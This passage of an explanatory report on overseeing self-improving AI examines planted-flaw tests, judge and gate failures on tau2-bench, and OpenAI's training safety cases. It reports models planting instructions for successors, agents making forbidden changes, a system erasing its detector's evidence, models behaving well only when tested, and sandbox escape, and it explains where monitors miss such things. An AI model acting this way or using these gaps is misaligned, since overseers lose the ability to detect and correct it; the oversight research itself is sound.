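Zero misses in 300 planted flaws would show, with 95% confidence, that the miss rate is below about 1%. A single miss would raise that limit to about 1.6%. If the overseers spread the 300 flaws evenly over three places, zero misses would show only that the miss rate in each place is below about 3%.

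The flaws also have to be independent. Appendices to *Recoverability and Verifier Strength* describe a language-model judge that wrongly accepted four conversations, all of them attempts at the same task. The upper limit on its false acceptance rate was 20% when each conversation was counted separately, but 37% when each task was counted once. Similarly, testing five small variations on each of 60 flaws may provide no more evidence than testing the 60 flaws alone, which would put the upper limit on the miss rate at about 5%.

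Most seriously, the limit applies only to flaws like those planted. People plant the flaws they can think of, but a proposer under selection keeps the changes that pass, which can include flaws nobody thought to plant. Suppose an evaluator misses 1% of familiar flaws and half of an unfamiliar kind that makes up a tenth of all real flaws. Its overall miss rate is then 5.9%, although a test with 300 familiar flaws would probably find few or no misses.

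Real incidents can add test cases to the set. According to The Standard's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain*, OpenAI published six reports in September on unexpected model behaviour, including cases where models inserted instructions for future versions of themselves. Overseers could plant similar instructions in a system's notes and count how many their checks find. The reports alone can't give a miss rate, and OpenAI warned against treating them as evidence of how often misalignment occurs.

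Overseers should plant some of the flaws in the evaluator itself. For example, they might switch off a log, leave an old score in the archive after a test changes, or replace a judge with a program that always gives the same answer.

### A gate that ignored half its instructions

An evaluator can reach that last condition without anyone tampering with it. Before training a model, the platform in *Recoverability and Verifier Strength* used a language-model judge to score the diversity of each training set from 0 to 1, and rejected sets with low scores. The judge's instructions were to reward data built from many different starting tasks and to penalise data in which one or a few tasks supplied most of the examples.

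The researchers gave the judge training sets built from three starting tasks. They raised the largest task's share of the examples from 33% to 83%, but the judge returned 0.250 in all 40 runs. They then removed every mention of imbalance from its input, and the score stayed at 0.250. Half of the judge's instructions had no effect, but the platform's staff had assumed that it worked because it always returned a number.

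With six starting tasks, the same judge did respond to imbalance, and its average score fell from 0.94 to 0.37. Two larger models also responded when given the three-task sets. Because a gate can work in one setting and fail in another that looks almost the same, the researchers recommend repeating the deletion test, which took them 40 calls to the judge, whenever the model, the prompt or the request format changes.

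A more precise instruction corrected the fault. When the prompt limited the score to 0.10 if one task supplied more than half of the examples, the judge stayed within that limit in all 30 runs, compared with none of 30 under the original wording. The researchers also checked whether the judge's technical settings took effect and found that three did not. In one case, the company's gateway dropped the required output format from each request without reporting an error.

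The deletion test shows that a score depends on a property, but not that it depends on it correctly. For that, the researchers compare a verifier's verdicts with those of a trusted reference:

*σ* = (*AR* − *ar*) / √[(*A* + *a*)(*A* + *r*)(*R* + *a*)(*R* + *r*)]

Here *A* and *R* are the numbers of correct acceptances and rejections, and *a* and *r* are the numbers of false acceptances and rejections. This is the Matthews correlation, which is 1 for perfect agreement. A gate that accepts every change gets 0, even if 95% of the changes are good and its accuracy is 95%.

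The researchers measured *σ* on tau2-bench, a benchmark in which agents talk to simulated customers and edit a company's database. On 80 conversations about air travel, a language-model judge made 30 correct acceptances, 38 correct rejections, 4 false acceptances and 8 false rejections, so its *σ* was 0.70. A simpler check, which compared the agent's actions with a list of expected ones, had nearly the same *σ* of 0.67. But the judge accepted 10% of the bad conversations and rejected 21% of the good ones, while the simpler check accepted 21% of the bad ones and rejected 12% of the good ones. The difference was not significant with only 20 tasks, but it illustrates why overseers need to know both error rates in addition to a single measure of strength.

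An average score can also hide how much a change affects behaviour. Three accepted edits to the agent's instructions altered the outcome of 17% of tasks beyond normal variation. Eighteen outcomes changed from failure to success and 20 from success to failure, so the average barely moved. Restoring a saved copy of the instructions brought the original behaviour back. Asking a model to undo the edits without that copy left the share of tasks with their original outcome 16 percentage points below the normal level.

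The researchers' test of whether weaker checks select worse changes was inconclusive, partly because the best edit was only about seven points better than the average one, so even a random choice might not do much worse. They estimate they would have needed 220 tasks instead of 20. A trial of a gate can also be inconclusive if the proposals it screens are all about equally good.

### When evaluators disagree about the outcome

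Measuring harm outside the gate requires a separate evaluator, and the choice of evaluator can decide the result. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) reports on 2,160 tau2-bench conversations about air travel and retail orders. When a language-model judge evaluated the same conversation twice, it gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time. But it agreed with the benchmark's own scoring, which checks the final state of the database, only 56.2% of the time, and it passed 92% of the conversations that the benchmark failed.

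Im and a colleague also labelled 120 conversations by hand. In 11 of them, the agent made a database change it should have refused, such as cancelling a ticket against company policy. The table compares several evaluators on these 11 conversations and on the 55 that the two labellers considered fully correct. The judges read full transcripts.

| Evaluator | Forbidden changes passed (of 11) | Correct conversations failed (of 55) |
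|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 10 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 9 | 4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with the policy document | 0 | 40 |
| Rule-based check | 0 | 2 |
| Benchmark's own scoring | 0 | 9 |

With the policy document, GPT-5.6 Sol caught every forbidden change but also failed 73% of the correct conversations. Reporting only its miss rate would make it look perfect.

The rule-based check tests only whether the task called for a change to the database and whether one occurred. Its perfect record on forbidden changes follows from the definition, because Im counted a change as forbidden only if the task called for none. But the check missed 29 of the 53 conversations in which the two people judged that the agent was wrong to make or withhold a change. In most of those 29, the task called for a change, but the agent made the wrong one or made it at the wrong time.

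The human labels were also an imperfect reference. The two labellers worked for the same organisation and had met to settle the criteria, but they agreed on whether the agent had followed the policy in only 74% of conversations. No automatic evaluator did better on this question than a rule that always answered "compliant".

### Gates with no measurable effect

Im also tested whether gates reduced forbidden changes. Without gates, these changes occurred in 11.1% of conversations. In the strictest condition, a verifier checked each change before it took effect, and the agent could revise a rejected change twice before the system blocked it and ended the conversation.

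Im compared this condition with no gates in eight tests, covering two outcomes for each combination of two agent models and two domains. Even if gates had no effect, eight independent tests would have a 34% chance of producing at least one result significant at the 5% level. Im therefore used the Holm correction, which multiplies the smallest *p*-value by the number of tests. This raised the smallest *p*-value from 0.030 to 0.24, so no effect was significant.

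In that strongest result, for GPT-4.1 on retail orders, the gates made performance worse, turning 17 successes into failures and only four failures into successes. Records of individual conversations suggest that this happened because the verifier saw a digest that kept only the first 800 characters of each message. In one case, the status of an order began at character 950, so the verifier rejected a legitimate request five times because it could not confirm the status. In retail, 59% of database results exceeded the limit, compared with 27% in air travel.

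Im traced this fault in two conversations but did not rerun the experiment with a repaired verifier, so it is uncertain how much of the pattern the fault explains. The lack of a significant effect doesn't show that gates are useless. In the air travel conversations with GPT-4.1-mini, 11 had a forbidden change only without gates and four had one only with gates, a difference that a larger trial might confirm. Still, anyone who knew only that the gates were in place would have thought they added protection.

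### What published studies measure

Few studies of self-improving systems collect the evidence needed for such a comparison. Chen and colleagues audited 90 studies and found that 60% tested on tasks not used for selection. They also recorded how many studies reported other kinds of evidence.

| Evidence | Share of the 90 studies | What it helps to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison with a matched budget | 37% | A gain that came only from more search |
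| Outside tests of two or more full runs | 22% | One lucky run |
| Loop run with useless or random feedback | 19% | A gain that came only from selecting high scores |
| Internal and outside scores for the same rounds | 11% | A rising proxy score with flat performance |

Only six studies combined outside tests during the run, repeated runs and a matched budget. In 14 studies, the system changed its own evaluator, rubric or tests, and eight of those studies reported no fixed outside reference for the changes.

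These counts are approximate because an AI assistant proposed most of the codes and people checked only some of them. The assistant's initial codes matched the final human decisions on 81% of the items in a random sample. A missing entry means only that the study did not report that test; its system might still have passed.

Evidence that a system has become better at improving itself was rarer still. Chen and colleagues recommend a *swap test*, in which an earlier and a later version of the improvement procedure start from the same system with the same budget. Only 4 of the 26 studies that claimed a better procedure ran one.

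Improvement procedures should be compared from a common starting point because some systems may be easier to improve than others. Suppose any procedure gains 0.1 when it starts from system A and 0.8 when it starts from system B. If researchers observe an earlier procedure only on A and a later one only on B, the later one will seem far better, although the two are equally good. Comparing the scores of A and B might not reveal the problem, since the two systems may perform equally well and still differ in how easy they are to improve.

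The same problem arises in tests of gates when the gate and the proposer improve together. If fewer harmful changes get through, the new gate may be better, or the new proposer may be proposing fewer of them. Overseers could separate these explanations by testing both the old and new gates with both the old and new proposers, from the same starting version. Pairing the old gate with the new proposer would show how quickly a gate becomes less effective as the system gets stronger.

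The audited studies were about improvement rather than safety. A study could report every kind of evidence in the table without including any planted harmful changes, and its results would then provide little information about *U*.

### Safety cases for training

AI companies have begun to describe the evidence they would want before training a stronger model. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured and defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The UK's AI Security Institute extends the idea to training and has planned research on sketching safety cases for models more advanced than today's.

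OpenAI published guidelines on 29 September 2026 for the reinforcement learning stage, in which a model learns from rewards. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* divides them into three parts:

- *Alignment training*: developers remove training tasks that reward cheating, penalise attempts to exploit the rest, and track whether the model recognises that it is in a test. Automated graders do not see the model's written reasoning, so that training does not teach it to hide its intentions.
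- *Containment*: developers use versions of the model from the training run itself to look for ways out of its restricted environment, then close them.
- *Monitoring*: a live monitor looks for harmful actions, alerts a person and can pause the run. Developers keep the agents' records in storage that nobody can overwrite.

Several of these measures address failures in earlier experiments. Records that the system cannot rewrite would have stopped the Darwin Gödel Machine from removing the evidence its detector needed, provided it also could not change the logging code. Hiding the system's reasoning from the graders preserves that reasoning as evidence that training has not directly shaped.

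OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that they would be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reported that the company had introduced them, along with a safety review before each model moves from research to internal use and then to public release. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the commentator thezvi doubted that the September proposal would be enough but considered it far ahead of existing practice, if OpenAI carried it out in full.

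Carrying it out would still leave parts of the argument unproved. The guidelines call for a monitor with high recall, meaning a low miss rate, but developers can measure recall only on misbehaviour they already know about. Testing a sandbox by trying to break out of it has the same limitation, and hundreds of failed attempts by similar models are weaker evidence than hundreds of independent ones. Penalising the cheating that graders detect may also leave the model with the kinds they do not detect, which would move the gap within training instead of shrinking it.

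OpenAI describes its protections as layers, so that if one fails, others can prevent or limit harm. As with pairs of judges, extra layers add less if they miss the same things. A model that recognised tests could behave well in both the alignment tests and the sandbox exercises, so both layers could fail for the same reason. A safety case would need to include how often the layers miss the same planted action, as well as each layer's own miss rate.

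A safety case is also an argument about a particular context, and each accepted change to a self-improving system alters that context. The September guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, but a model can also influence its successor through code and data it produces in internal use. A safety case for training would have to state which later changes make it invalid. Otherwise, a company could keep relying on it after a new tool, a rewritten monitor or a stronger model had made one of its assumptions false.

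OpenAI has asked outsiders to test part of its reasoning. It signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. One of them, Apollo Research, will spend four months examining four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting their developers' intentions, that strong tests do not elicit subversion, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind subversion would be detectable.

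The strength of the evidence for the claim about internal use depends heavily on whether monitors would detect subversion. If models had made three attempts and the monitors missed half of all attempts, the chance of seeing none would be one in eight. With monitors that missed 5%, it would be about one in 8,000. Planting simulated attempts in the records of internal use, without telling the people and models reviewing those records, would directly estimate the miss rate for attempts like the simulated ones.
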